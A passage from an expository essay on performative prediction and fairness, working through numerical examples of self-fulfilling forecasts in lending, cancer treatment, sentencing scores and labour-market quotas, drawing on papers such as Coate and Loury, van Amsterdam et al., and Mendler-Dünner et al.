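Suppose lenders forecast a single default rate for each group and add the surcharge whenever the forecast is above 40%. In both groups, 32% default without the surcharge and 50% with it. If lenders start by forecasting 50% for group A, they add the surcharge and half of A defaults. If they start by forecasting 32% for group B, they don't add it and 32% of B defaults. Both forecasts are right and stable, although the groups are identical apart from how lenders treat them. The two self-confirming beliefs in Coate and Loury's labour market are stable in the same sense.

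A stable forecast does not always exist. The hospital in the previous section stopped its follow-up care whenever the care had worked. It has no stable forecast, because any forecast above 25% leads to a rate of 15% and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 30%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1954 result, due to Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, that some forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If the hospital instead gave more care the higher the forecast, so that the rate started at 30% and fell by half a point for each percentage point forecast, a forecast of 20% would come true.

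A stable model also need not be the best one available. A performatively optimal model minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), its error on the data it produces itself. With squared error, the forecast of 50% for group A has an average error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a forecast of 32% would have an error of 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.22, once lenders had acted on it. The more accurate forecast is also the less harmful one here, but only because of these particular numbers. If the surcharge drove 90% of borrowers into default, a forecast of 90% would have an error of only 0.09, and a lender who cared only about accuracy would choose it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means moving the world to where it is easier to predict. Either can make a model accurate, so accuracy alone isn't evidence of learning.

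### Calibration after a harmful decision

In the lending example, the forecast for group A was harmful from the start. A model can also predict patients' prospects accurately at first and do harm because of how doctors use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have the worse prognosis, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

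Suppose the hospital at first gives everyone radiotherapy. Six months later, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours are alive. Without radiotherapy, the figures would be 70% and 20%. A model trained on these patients correctly forecasts 70% and 50%, and the hospital decides to treat only patients whose forecast is above 60%. Suppose also that group A has 80 patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing ones, while group B has 20 and 80.

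| Six-month survival | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% |
| Group A | 66% | 60% |
| Group B | 54% | 30% |

Thirty more patients die, 24 of them in group B, and the gap between the groups grows from 12 points to 30. Of those 30 points, 12 are independent of the prediction, and the prediction caused the other 18.

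At the same time, the model's AUC, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the patients the model ranked lower now die more often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions, and that the reverse can happen too. When doctors give an effective drug to high-risk patients, those patients' outcomes move closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might keep the harmful policy and abandon the helpful one.

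Calibration does better, at least once, because the error is large and visible. The model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each type of patient, the treatment stayed the same or makes no difference to survival. The forecast of 50% was right because half of these patients survived with radiotherapy. For it to remain right after the hospital withdraws radiotherapy, half must survive without it. So a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes.

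The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. With more features, a model could give the same score to some patients who benefit from a change in treatment and others who are harmed by it. If the gains and losses cancelled out, the score would stay calibrated even though using it changed which patients survived.

This result is compatible with King and Mertens's claim that self-fulfilling predictions give no error signal, because the signal depends on whether the model was accurate to begin with. If a faulty model had forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours from the beginning, and nobody had tested it on earlier patients, the hospital would have withdrawn the treatment, seen 20% survive, and noticed nothing wrong. A model that starts out accurate does give a signal, but doctors may misread it, as with the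 mortality score described earlier, and conclude that the model was too optimistic.

So they retrain it. The new model forecasts 70% and 20%, and is calibrated for both kinds of tumour and both groups. Since 20% is below the threshold, the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy, and the next year's data match the forecast. The model is now performatively stable. The hospital has also stopped collecting data on how patients with fast-growing tumours do when treated, so the evidence that half of them could survive will disappear unless someone keeps the old records.

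Calibration can therefore show that patients with a given score survive, under their current care, as often as the score predicts. It can't show how many would survive with different care, or how much of the gap between groups A and B the hospital caused.

### What a true statistic leaves out

The retrained model's 20% is accurate, so a defender of fairness norms needs an objection that doesn't depend on the figure being wrong. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, offers one. She argues that a statistical belief about a group includes an implicit idea of the circumstances in which the statistic would hold, which she calls its modal profile. Someone who has the right number but the wrong modal profile will apply the number to cases where it doesn't belong. Munton calls such a belief accurate but not projectible to those cases. A doctor makes this mistake if they learn that 20% of patients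 with fast-growing tumours survive and take this to be simply how dangerous the tumours are. The mistake can occur in any statistical reasoning, and Munton thinks it also explains much of what troubles people about demographic generalisations.

The false belief here is the doctor's belief about the tumours, and someone can accept the 20% without sharing it. Munton's objection also depends on where one wants to apply the statistic. The figure is projectible to next year's patients if the hospital doesn't change its policy, and a small institution often needs nothing more. The credit union, for example, wants to know how many of next month's borrowers will default in the market as it is.

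In a later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), Munton goes further and argues that neglecting a base rate can sometimes serve knowledge. She assumes that people learn what is possible from their experience of what is actual. Someone who always proportions belief to the evidence may therefore know the world as it is but become worse at seeing how it could be different. This answers part of Gendler's dilemma, because the neglect that Gendler counts as an epistemic cost may also have an epistemic benefit. But a person who neglects the rate to keep other possibilities in view still has a less accurate picture of the present, and one could presumably learn both the rate and the reasons it might change.

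In *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, Emerick and Hildebrand extend Munton's approach from belief to policy. They divide the usual argument for racial profiling into a description (members of a group have committed a crime more often), an induction (they will continue to do so) and a norm (so police should watch them more closely). They object to the induction, whereas most objections concern the description or the norm. All observed copper has expanded when heated, and the next piece probably will too, because physical laws explain the pattern. But if every man in a room is a third son, there's no reason to expect the next man to enter to be one, unless the room belongs to a society for third sons.

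They argue that patterns in social groups are more like the third sons than the copper, because these patterns depend on background conditions that people can change, sometimes merely by classifying one another. Anyone basing a policy on such a pattern therefore first has to explain why it holds, check that the same conditions will apply, and consider how the policy will affect those conditions. They give the example of parents who believe that girls need less food than boys and feed them less. The girls then grow up smaller and do need less food. Profiling can similarly create the data that people use to justify it.

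Emerick and Hildebrand conclude that someone who skips these steps has no justification for the induction, even if the person is confident that the pattern isn't accidental and is willing to bet on it. This seems too strong. A self-fulfilling policy makes its own prediction more reliable for as long as it lasts, and an insurer with decades of steady figures can have good reason to expect the same next year without knowing why they are steady. Emerick and Hildebrand are more convincing about choosing between policies, which requires knowing what each one would lead to. A record that comes entirely from one policy doesn't show what the others would lead to.

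They also use the argument to distinguish profiling from affirmative action, which relies on group statistics too but tends to weaken the pattern it starts from. Whether it weakens the pattern is an empirical question, and in Coate and Loury's model affirmative action can also entrench the gap.

Calibration cannot establish an individual's risk, as Hu (2024) shows in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Yet critics sometimes speak as if fairness norms deny a fact of this kind, such as a particular applicant's risk. Everyone belongs to many groups, which complicates the common claim that a score calibrated within racial groups "means the same thing" for everyone regardless of race. In Hu's example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk among Black people and among white people, and also among 20-year-olds and among 35-year-olds. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score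 of 8. As a white person or a 20-year-old, her risk is 80%. But the score isn't calibrated by sex, and the risk is 67.5% among women who score 8 and 70% among white women of 20 who do. Calibration by race doesn't establish which of these figures is Emily's. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group at once.

Hu's argument applies to any imperfect score, with or without feedback. It also counts against some defenders of fairness norms, because she argues that other group measures have the same problem when people use them to say what is fair to an individual. Her argument doesn't undermine the group figures themselves. A lender with a thousand loans can plan around an 80% average without knowing more about Emily. But a critic who objects that a norm makes the lender ignore Emily's "true" risk would first have to say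 which of the figures that is.

Performativity adds one more way of classifying people. A patient with a fast-growing tumour belongs both to the patients who have a 50% chance with radiotherapy and to the patients who have a 20% chance without it. The hospital decides which chance applies, whereas it has no control over Emily's age or sex.

### False, or true under current policy?

A good deal of this dispute goes away once one writes out the claims that someone might make about group B at the hospital.

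| Claim about group B | Is it true? |
| --- | --- |
| 30% of last year's patients survived six months | Yes |
| About 30% of next year's patients will survive if the hospital keeps its policy | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| 30% would survive if the hospital treated everyone | No, 54% would |
| B would do as well as A if the hospital treated everyone | No, A's rate would be 66% |

If a fairness norm required the hospital to disbelieve either of the first two claims, the charge that it denies facts would be correct. Performativity wouldn't answer that charge, because it explains why the claims are true. But a norm that forbids the hospital to cite the 30% as a reason for withholding treatment doesn't deny a fact, because that use of the figure depends on the third claim, or something close to it, and the third claim is false. As the last row shows, defenders can also be wrong about what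 would happen under another policy, in this example if they infer from the existence of feedback that the groups would otherwise be equal.

Munton, Emerick and Hildebrand therefore show that a self-fulfilled group difference holds under current policy, and that people who rely on it often assume more than that. They don't show that the difference is an illusion. How much the qualification "under current policy" matters depends on whether the institution can change the policy. It adds almost nothing for the credit union, because other lenders set the rates that burden its borrowers, but it matters more for the hospital, which sets the policy itself.

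### Who can take a base rate as given?

A measure called performative power makes this difference between institutions more exact. *Performative Power* (2022), the paper that introduced it, defines it as a firm's ability to steer the people who deal with it. To calculate it, one takes each action open to the firm, such as changing a scoring rule, and works out how far each person's data would move as a result. One then averages over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest average that any of its actions could produce:

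*P* = max over actions *f* of the average of dist(*z*, *z*\_*f*),

where *z* is a person's data as things stand, *z*\_*f* is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist measures how far apart they are.

Suppose one bank makes nearly all the loans to group A, and count a distance of 1 for each person whose outcome changes between default and repayment. If the bank drops its surcharge, 180 of every 1,000 borrowers repay instead of defaulting, so its performative power is at least 0.18. The credit union can't affect who defaults by changing its terms, so its power is close to zero. Both institutions can truthfully report that half of group A defaults, but the bank is reporting the result of its own prices.

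The paper also models people who adjust their behaviour or records to satisfy a firm's scoring rule. A monopoly can have a lot of power over them. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and when firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, two firms can be enough to bring it down to zero. If one of two identical lenders demands something burdensome, its applicants go to the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the economist Oskar Morgenstern made a related point in 1928, that a monopoly forecaster changes the economy more than one of several competing forecasters does.

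Market share alone is a poor guide, however. If the credit union offered to take over its members' old debts at an ordinary rate, it could prevent many of their defaults despite its small size. Small lenders may also rely on the same predictor. If twenty lenders each have 5% of the market and all buy the same score from one credit bureau, each lender can plausibly treat default rates as given, but the bureau can't, because a change in its score would reach every borrower at once.

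The same goes for legislators, because a law against the surcharge would bind every lender. Critics tend to picture a fairness norm as requiring a single firm to ignore the risks it faces, but legislators need to know the risk lenders would face if all of them stopped charging it. For group A, that risk is 32%, so a law that treated 50% as fixed would rest on a factual mistake.

### Courts and the people who build their tools

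A judge has little influence over the crime rate, but she almost completely controls whether the defendant in front of her goes to prison. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) argues that this makes courtroom risk scores potentially self-fulfilling. A high score can lead to a prison sentence, and prison can make people more likely to reoffend, for instance by cutting them off from family and work or by introducing them to gangs. If they do reoffend, the score was right, but "for the wrong reasons", as the paper puts it.

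Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept, with evidence for each step, and don't claim to have found a defendant to whom this happened. Judges report using the scores, though they also often depart from them, and several studies find that people sent to prison reoffend more than similar people given other sentences. In the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, the judge cited the COMPAS score when ruling out probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that it should also have asked what it would have done if the score had been low.

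One proposal is for developers to build tools that give a separate prediction for each possible sentence. A tool might report that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending when the risk is 60% after prison and 40% after probation. A judge who reads the single figure as a fact about the defendant will lean toward prison, and a prison sentence would make the figure accurate. With both figures, she can see that part of the risk depends on her own decision. The two figures don't settle which sentence to give, because prison also prevents some crimes while it lasts and courts have aims besides preventing crime. But a norm that required the second figure would give the judge more facts.

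Such predictions are difficult to produce. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that judges have, by a statistical fluke, imprisoned people with blue hair especially often. Because prison increases reoffending, blue hair now predicts it. Membership of a violent white supremacist organisation also predicts reoffending, but would do so whatever the sentence. They suggest comparing people who received the same sentence, because among them blue hair should no longer predict reoffending, while membership still should. They admit the test is crude. It can fail if judges also respond to signs of danger that nobody recorded. Some blue-haired prisoners would then be in prison only because of their hair, so blue-haired prisoners would be less dangerous on average than the rest, and blue hair would seem to protect against reoffending.

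Responsibility for a self-fulfilling prediction is easy to lose track of. King and Mertens observe that, when asked to justify the outcome, the analyst can say she only predicted it, and the person who acted on the prediction can say he only relied on it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that both have duties. They say developers should make the effects of each sentence visible and answer for harm that results when they don't. Judges should take those effects into account, and defendants should be able to challenge a score that may be self-fulfilling. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) extend the demand to regulators and complain that research on algorithmic fairness has paid the problem little attention.

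One objection is that these duties would make the tools so expensive that courts would lose their benefits, including low scores that keep people out of prison. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they aren't asking for a moratorium. A judge's unaided hunch about who is dangerous can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to audit than a score.

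## Can an institution end the conflict by changing outcomes?

If the hospital in the previous section gives radiotherapy to everyone again, the gap between its two groups shrinks from 30 points to 12. Some researchers hope that, if base rates respond to policy, a sufficiently powerful institution might make them equal, closing even the part of the gap that it did not cause. Calibration and error-rate balance would then no longer have to conflict, because equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the impossibility result.

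An institution can also partly resolve the conflict without changing anyone's behaviour. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions. The lender in the first section could equalise its error rates by surcharging 338 of group A's high-risk borrowers, all of group B's high-risk borrowers and 65 of group B's low-risk borrowers. A credit bureau could lead it to do so by reporting a risk of 0.80 for those 338 borrowers and 0.35 for everyone else in A. In B, it would report 0.65 for the borrowers to be surcharged and 0.20 for the rest. All four scores are calibrated, and the lender would surcharge everyone with a score above 0.5. But these scores group some high-risk borrowers with low-risk ones, and a surcharged borrower still has an 80% risk in A and a 65% risk in B. Removing that difference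 while keeping error rates equal would require equal base rates or perfect prediction.

### One rule for everyone

In the simplified version of Coate and Loury's labour market, 60% of one group and 10% of another train for the better job, and the rates differ only because employers expect them to. If a law made every employer hire anyone who passed the test, training would be equally worthwhile in both groups, so 60% of each would train. A pass would then be equally good evidence of training in both groups and the error rates would match, so the law would end the conflict while treating everyone the same.

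Coate and Loury consider a rule of this kind but doubt that a regulator could enforce it, because the regulator would need to see everything the employer sees. An outsider would have trouble judging, for example, whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

A single hiring rule can remove a disparity that employers' beliefs created, but not one that has another cause. Suppose the cost of training is spread evenly from zero to the full wage in one group, and from zero to twice the wage in another. If training adds 50 percentage points to everyone's chance of a job, 50% of the first group and 25% of the second will train. Somerstep and colleagues prove that when training costs more in one group, only hiring rules under which nobody trains can satisfy all the usual fairness criteria in this kind of market.

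### Weighting skills by group

In Somerstep and colleagues' main model, a worker's skill determines how likely the worker is to be productive, but the firm sees only an interview result. Workers can train to raise their skill, and they do so if the better chance of a job is worth the effort. The researchers judge a hiring policy by the workforce it produces once older workers have retired and new ones have decided how much to train.

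They set the firm two goals. Equality of responses means the same share of each group ends up productive. Equality of treatment means the groups in this eventual workforce have the same hiring rate, error rates and predictive values. Equal predictive values mean that among hired workers, the same share of each group is productive, and that this is also true among rejected workers. If a firm meets both goals, a worker's group doesn't help predict whether that worker is productive or has a job.

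If one group starts with less skill or faces higher training costs, a firm that can only choose a minimum interview result for each group can't both close the gap and equalize error rates. Closing the gap requires different minimums, while equal error rates require the same minimum for everyone.

The firm has more options when workers have several skills, some they can improve and some they can't, because it can choose how much weight to give each skill in each group. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such policies meet both goals, given enough skills of each kind. The numbers below satisfy the equations in their proof. In this example, all four skills matter equally for productivity, they vary by the same amount in both groups, and workers raise a trainable skill by an amount equal to the weight the firm gives it.

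| Skill | A: average at start | A: weight | A: after training | B: average at start | B: weight | B: after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (trainable) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (trainable) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 (fixed) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 (fixed) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.3 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

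Group B starts 0.2 behind group A. The firm puts more weight on trainable skills for B than for A, so B's workers gain 1.0 in total and A's gain 0.8, which closes the gap. The weights on fixed skills compensate for this, so hiring scores have the same average (2.37), spread and relation to total skill in both groups.

Somerstep and colleagues present this as reform without discrimination, and at the level of groups it is, though an individual might disagree. A worker with a level of 3 in the second skill and 1 in each of the others scores 2.0 in group A and 2.8 in group B, and a higher score means a better chance of a job. The firm would be using group membership openly, and a rejected applicant from A with a strong second skill would have reason to complain.

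The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The firm must have enough performative power to change how a whole population trains, which a single employer among hundreds lacks. It must also know in advance how each group will respond, which Somerstep and colleagues list as a limitation. The outcome must be one that people can change. The proof covers a gap in starting skill or a gap in training costs, but not both together, although a simulation with both came close to equality. Because the researchers look only at the eventual workforce, the theorem doesn't show how the groups fare before then.

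### Raising the stakes

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, leave the groups' costs as they are and change how much a decision matters. In their model, people choose whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying their taxes in full. An algorithm then uses imperfect evidence to give each person a favourable decision (no audit, say) or an unfavourable one. Let *T* be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and *F* the chance for someone who doesn't. The stakes, *r*, are how much better off the favourable decision leaves a person. Someone whose cost of complying is *c* will comply if

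*c* ≤ *r*(*T* − *F*).

The authority first adjusts the algorithm until *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, if necessary by making some decisions partly at random. This wastes information when the evidence about one group is better. (In Penn and Patty's proof, half of the people who don't comply get the favourable decision, but this construction is meant only to show that a solution exists.) The authority then changes the stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. After that, the two groups have the same error rates, and a favourable decision is equally informative about both.

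Suppose the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. People with negative costs comply without any incentive, so 50% of X and 16% of Y do. If *T* − *F* is 0.5, stakes of 2 for X and 4 for Y raise compliance to 84% in both groups. The drawback is that the same decision matters twice as much to a member of Y as to a member of X.

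The authority can double the stakes for Y, meaning the difference between the two outcomes, with either a larger reward or a larger fine. Behaviour in the model is the same either way, but the choice determines whether Y's members gain or lose. Penn and Patty mention means-tested benefits and penalties scaled to income as cases where the same decision has different consequences. But a larger fine for a group that already finds it harder to comply would be hard to call fair, even if every error rate were equal.

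Penn and Patty therefore add two criteria to error-rate balance and equal predictive value. Equal stakes means the same decision has the same consequences for everyone. Aligned incentives means the system never makes compliance rarer than it would be with no incentive. All four criteria can hold together if and only if there is a non-negative threshold such that the same share of each group has compliance costs below it. The authority can then set equal stakes that lead exactly those people to comply.

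| Costs in X (average, standard deviation) | Costs in Y | Comply without incentives (X, Y) | What equalises compliance | Comply afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Higher stakes for Y | 84% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Equal stakes | 84% |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50%, 84% | Equal stakes that penalise compliance | 16% |

In the first row, complying is uniformly harder for Y, so equal stakes cannot produce equal compliance. In the second, all four criteria hold. In the third, equal stakes produce equal compliance only if the authority punishes people for complying, which lowers compliance to 16% in both groups.

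Penn and Patty stress that the second case is not a rare coincidence, because it still holds after small changes in the costs. But it leaves the authority little freedom. If the two cost curves cross only once, a given algorithm allows only one level of stakes, which may be far too harsh or too lenient for the offence. The whole approach also requires people to choose their behaviour after learning how the system works, so Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal records.

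### Quotas and the incentive to train

Governments more often intervene through quotas. Coate and Loury study one that requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. In the simplified market, it works quickly. If the group at 10% is a small minority, employers keep hiring 60% of the other group and raise this group's rate to 60% by hiring everyone who passes the test and 38% of those who fail. Training still adds 31 percentage points to a worker's chance of getting the job, so 41% of the next cohort train. Employers would then hire those who pass even without the quota, so the government could end it.

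The same quota can backfire when the test is more revealing. In an example from Coate and Loury, half of trained workers pass the test and the other half get an unclear result, while 10% of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. The cost of training is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1, the job is worth 0.8 to a worker, and employers lose five times as much from an untrained hire as they gain from a trained one. Employers therefore hire someone with an unclear result only if they think at least half of that person's group is trained.

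| | Group A | Group B before the quota | Group B under the quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom employers hire | Pass or unclear | Pass only | Pass, unclear and 61% of those who fail |
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 10% | 0% | 65% |
| Share who train | 72% | 40% | 28% |
| Share who get the job | 75% | 20% | 75% |

The quota gives both groups the same share of jobs, but it also gives members of B less reason to train, because most untrained members of B now get the job. Among the people hired, 96% of A's are trained, compared with 37% of B's. Employers who thought poorly of group B before the quota now have better evidence for their view. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. It arises here when B makes up a tenth of the workforce or less, because it is then cheaper for employers to hire untrained members of B than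 to turn away good candidates from A.

Coate and Loury prove that the same thing can happen with other tests and costs. As a rough guide, they say a quota will remove the difference in beliefs when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training wouldn't pay for the average worker even under the best incentives. Even then the result may be unwelcome, since the quota could lower employers' opinion of A instead of raising their opinion of B. And if B already faces higher training costs, a modest quota can widen the gap in training while narrowing the gap in jobs. They think rewarding workers directly for getting ahead is more reliable, which resembles Penn and Patty's second step when the higher stakes take the form of a reward.

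### Fair rules with unfair results

Borrowers can also lose from a rule meant to help them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the risk of default is below one in three. The lender breaks even at a risk of 20%. In group A, 90 of every 100 applicants have a 10% risk. In group B, 20 of every 100 have a 10% risk, 30 have a 30% risk and 50 have a 50% risk.

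| Loans per 100 applicants in B | Average change in B's scores |
| --- | --- |
| 20 (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 90 (the same rate as A) | −2.25 |

A rule that moves the lender part of the way toward equal lending rates helps B, but a rule that requires fully equal rates leaves B worse off than no rule at all. Liu and colleagues found that improvement, stagnation and decline are all possible under equal lending rates, or under a rule that the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. They also found that these rules do better when lenders underestimate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the extra loans then go to safer borrowers than the lenders think.

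When an institution acts on a model that meets its fairness standard, its actions can even make the model stop meeting that standard. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, simulate a model that predicts which loan applicants will come to own a home. By their figures, 30% of low-income applicants become owners without a loan and 81% with one. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in each of two groups, so 45% become owners, and a forecast of 45% is right for both groups. If lenders then approve 80% of low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, about 71% become owners, and the 45% forecast is wrong for that group alone.

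The model is now unfair by the standard of equal predictive values, even though the only change is that more people in the disadvantaged group bought homes. A regulator who watched only this measure would object to the improvement. Mishler and Dalmasso note that the model would still meet the standard of equal rates of positive predictions, which doesn't depend on outcomes. They recommend measuring what would happen under a fixed baseline decision, such as no loan, where the figure stays at 30% in both groups. This works as long as the policy changes only which decision people get, so it would not work in the labour market, where the policy also changes who trains.

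Zezulka and Genin, in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, suggest a simpler approach, which is to compare the inequality itself before and after an institution starts using a model. Their example is a score for jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment. The employment service in Flanders contacts high-risk jobseekers first, while the Austrian scheme offers only limited support to those with the worst prospects. The same score could therefore narrow the gap between men and women in one place and widen it in the other, and testing the score alone would not show which effect it would have.

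### A labour market in the laboratory

*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) describes a test of a temporary policy on people. The researchers paid 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine to play workers and firms, and labelled each worker green or purple. In each round, a computer paired workers with firms at random. The worker decided whether to pay for training while the firm, which could see the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. A firm profited from hiring only if the chance that the worker had trained was at least two in three. Everyone could see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired so far.

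For the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, so it was never profitable for purple workers. For the next ten rounds, it cost everyone 200. Firms then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. The subsidy was 200 tokens for ten rounds in some sessions, 900 tokens for ten rounds in others, and 200 tokens for twenty rounds in the rest. In the last ten rounds, there was no subsidy. The table gives the hiring rates for green and purple workers.

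| Stage | 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 200 tokens, 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal training costs | 91%, 14% | 90%, 17% | 84%, 10% |
| Equal training costs | 89%, 52% | 90%, 54% | 83%, 63% |
| Subsidy | 73%, 70% | 72%, 86% | 69%, 85% |
| After the subsidy | 72%, 42% | 78%, 52% | 71%, 63% |

Equalising costs removed at least half of the gap. The rest was a self-fulfilled disparity, because it persisted even though workers of the two colours differed only in their history. The subsidy closed or reversed this remaining gap, but the gap returned when the subsidy ended. Even a subsidy of 900 tokens, which made hiring a purple worker profitable whether or not the worker had trained, had no lasting effect.

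In the sessions with the longer subsidy, the hiring gap fell from 20 points before the subsidy to 8 points after it, which Dianat and colleagues see as somewhat promising. But the gap shrank because firms hired fewer green workers. They hired purple workers at the same rate as before (63%), so the smaller gap is a weak argument for the policy.

The researchers also asked firms to estimate how likely it was that each worker had trained. These estimates changed much less than hiring did. They would have justified hiring a purple worker without the subsidy in only 42% of cases during the small ten-round subsidy, and in 67% during the twenty-round subsidy.

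The experiment doesn't test Coate and Loury's warning, because workers had no test to pass and those who were sure of the job had the most reason to train. Dianat and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, closer to Coate and Loury's model, in which workers trained more after a quota ended than during it. They also cite field evidence from the economist Conrad Miller that temporary affirmative action can have lasting benefits, which he attributes to employers improving how they hire. An hour in a laboratory with arbitrary colours is weak evidence about how long real stereotypes last, but it does show that removing the original cause of a gap, and then paying people to act as if the gap had gone, may not be enough to end it.

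### Who pays in the meantime?

In the simplified labour market described earlier, the law makes employers hire everyone who passes. In the first year, workers have already decided whether to train. Of every 100 people in the group in which 10% are trained, 35 pass, of whom 8 are trained and 27 are not. If a trained worker earns the employer one unit and an untrained worker loses the employer one unit, employers lose 19 units. In the next cohort, 60 of every 100 people train, and 48 trained and 12 untrained workers pass. Employers then earn 36 units a year from a group that earned them nothing before the law.

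The conflict is real in that first year, when an applicant who passes still has only a 23% chance of being trained if they belong to one group, against 80% in the other. The prospect of equal figures later doesn't change this. But the law requires employers to bear a loss, not to believe anything false, and they need the true figures to know how large the loss will be. The firm that weights skills by group and the authority that sets different stakes need even more accurate information about each group. So the first position, in its strongest form, depends on the group statistics that fairness norms supposedly deny. Critics would be mistaken to treat this year's 23% as a limit on what the law can achieve.

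Employers bear the first year's loss unless the government compensates them, and other policies put the cost on other people. If an authority equalizes error rates by using fines to increase the incentive to comply, the members of the disadvantaged group who still don't comply pay those fines. If lenders must make risky loans, the borrowers who default bear some of the cost.

The law may also cost employers 19 units every year while the trained share stays at 10%. This would happen if most of the group at 10% face training costs too high for the law to offset. A legislature can't tell from employers' existing records, or from a theorem, whether it faces this case. To find out, someone has to change the policy, or find a place where it has already changed, and see whether more people train.

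## What happens to group differences when the prediction is varied?

To find out how much feedback contributes to a group difference, researchers can vary the prediction, or who encounters it, and see whether the difference changes. Institutions rarely do this as part of their normal work, so even very large sets of records may not contain the answer.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a lender forecasts each borrower's risk of default from one figure, the ratio of debt to income, and charges more when the forecast is higher. For a ratio of *x* the forecast is 0.6*x*, and the forecasts are exactly right. At a ratio of 0.5, the lender forecasts 30% and 30% default. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

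- Debt alone causes default, so the default rate is 0.6*x* whatever the lender forecasts.
- Debt and the interest rate both cause default, so the default rate is 0.3*x* + 0.5*ŷ*, where *ŷ* is the forecast that determines the interest rate.

Suppose a new model halves every forecast. If debt alone matters, borrowers with a ratio of 0.5 still default 30% of the time. If the interest rate matters too, only 22.5% of them default. Data on a million more borrowers under the old model wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the model gave everyone with the same ratio the same forecast.

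Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the problem is general. The quantity they want is

*M*(*x*, *ŷ*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)],

which is the average outcome *Y* among people with characteristics *x* if someone set their prediction to *ŷ*. The "do" marks the difference between setting a prediction and merely noticing which one people received. If the prediction affects the outcome and follows from people's characteristics by a fixed rule, no amount of data from ordinary use determines *M*.

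They also show how large an error an institution can make by ignoring the effect of its own predictions. When the effect is linear, the extra squared error after a change of model grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. A large update to a model can therefore fail even if a small one seemed harmless.

### Ways to measure the effect

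The most natural solution is to make predictions partly random. If the lender adds a random amount to each forecast, borrowers with the same debt ratio get different forecasts, and any resulting difference in their default rates must come from the forecasts. The data still cover only the forecasts that each kind of borrower had some chance of getting, so random changes of a point or two would be little help in estimating the effect of halving the forecasts. When a prediction affects people only through a yes-or-no decision, randomizing the decision also works.

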